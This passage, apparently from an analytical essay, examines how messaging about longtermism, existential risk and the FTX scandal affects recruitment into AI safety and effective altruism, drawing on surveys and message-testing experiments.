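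The leaders saw larger differences between audiences than between countries. They valued outreach to very rich people 7.5 times as much as outreach to undergraduates at the top 20 universities, and outreach to current policymakers 5 times as much. All these numbers are rough. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, several found it rushed and difficult, and the organisers had invited people partly for their expertise in branding and funding.

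### After the collapse of FTX

FTX's bankruptcy ended the Future Fund, which had funded AI safety work, and linked effective altruism to a fraud. Nobody seems to have measured whether the bankruptcy put off researchers in Europe, Asia, Africa or Latin America.

Ahmed and her co-authors had wondered whether the community would still exist in 2023, but in 2024 she told Hendrix that it was bigger than ever. The growth in applications to MATS also came in roughly the three years after the collapse. This suggests that the scandal didn't ruin the field's reputation, though it may still have done harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public interest in AI rose enormously, so applications might have grown even faster without the scandal.

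The FTX scandal probably did more damage to effective altruism than to AI safety. Participation in the EA Survey fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024, about as much in the rest of the world as in the US and UK. People who stopped responding may have left because of FTX, lost interest for other reasons, or ignored the questionnaire.

Many people had never heard of the movement, so FTX's collapse can't have lowered their opinion of it. A computer scientist in Hanoi may know that FTX went bankrupt without connecting it to AI safety.

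Academics were suspicious of the field well before 2022. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered people who worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone trying to recruit you to their religion. Some people in the field accept part of the blame. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 safety experts about the movement's mistakes, and common answers included being too insular and putting people off with weird or extreme views.

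### Would different wording attract more people?

If the philosophy puts people off, a different argument for the same work should be more popular. Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* reports that members of the public consistently liked "longtermism" less than other terms, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well. People also generally preferred specific causes, including AI safety, to broad ideas such as effective altruism, Rethink Priorities found. At least one of the samples seems to have been British, since a forecasting question about the results was titled *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*

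Some people may have disliked the word "longtermism" more than the idea. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, which are easy to picture, while the description of longtermism called it a "view". *Long-termism vs existential risk* cites earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to messages about longtermism and existential risk. Law and colleagues' broken-glass exercise also raised support for longtermist statements by about as much outside rich Western countries as in them.

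Messages about extinction aren't especially popular either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI, shown four at a time. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. The team also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland, but tested the 18 messages only on Americans.

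The messages were meant to encourage actions such as signing a petition, which is different from choosing a career. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to think about death and stay effective, so a message that most people dislike could still be the best way to recruit a few researchers.

Another worry is that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines about either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

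In two experiments, the headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The next experiment found no such effect.

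Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to the British and American public. But many critics are worried about money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that rich countries' focus on existential risk increases investment in the digital economy while ignoring people who are suffering now, especially in the global South. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people think after reading headlines, so their result can't show how donors and governments divide their budgets.

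None of these experiments tested AI researchers or students in the countries where effective altruism has few members. A better test would be to advertise the same fellowship to computer science students in Warsaw, Nairobi and São Paulo, with a longtermist argument in half of the emails and an argument about people alive today in the other half. If 2% of students apply after one version and 3% after the other, the organisers would need about 3,800 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few groups outside the US and UK could reach that many.

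### Leaving longtermism out

Several organisations have stopped using longtermism to explain their work. Giving What We Can used to call one of its cause areas "creating a better future" and now calls it "reducing global catastrophic risks". A researcher there, commenting on *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, wrote that the organisation made the change because it wants to recommend causes that donors with different values can support, not for public relations. Donors may want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of future generations or people alive now.

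Other groups, such as CeSIA and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, seem to have chosen their messages more tactically. They probably expect talk of longtermism or extinction to put some audiences off, but their choice of messages doesn't show that they have tested whether it does.

Dropping the argument has drawbacks for people who believe it. *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* objects that a focus on global catastrophes neglects other longtermist work, such as reforming institutions, and ignores the possibility that the future will be bad. If factory farming continues forever, for example, helping humanity survive might do harm.

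Barnes also doubts that preventing catastrophes is better value than helping people directly if we count only those alive today. Shulman and Thornley's figures partly support this. Their $400 billion package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, or about 4.4 million worldwide if everyone faces the same risk. That is roughly $90,000 per life, while Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the best charities implies about $4,000. The AI part of the package costs only $10 billion, so it would match the charities if it produced a little over half of the total benefit. An effective altruist who rejects longtermism might therefore reasonably decide to buy malaria nets instead.

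### People who came for the philosophy

The philosophy has attracted some people and put others off. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, shaped their decision to join the field. Much of that writing is about reasoning and the danger of AI, so it isn't clear how much longtermism contributed. The Nigerian organiser who defended longtermism is a clearer example of someone drawn to the philosophy itself.

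People who joined can explain what attracted them, but people who were put off seldom leave any record. Suppose an argument about people alive today would recruit 13 students from a university. A longtermist argument would put off five of them but attract four others who would otherwise never have been interested. An organiser who uses the longtermist argument gets 12 recruits and can name four who came because of the philosophy, but she has no way of knowing about the five she lost.

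The philosophy probably had more influence on who joined when AI risk was an obscure subject. In 2015, a student in São Paulo had few ways to hear about it except from effective altruists and rationalists, but students there can now read about it in a newspaper.
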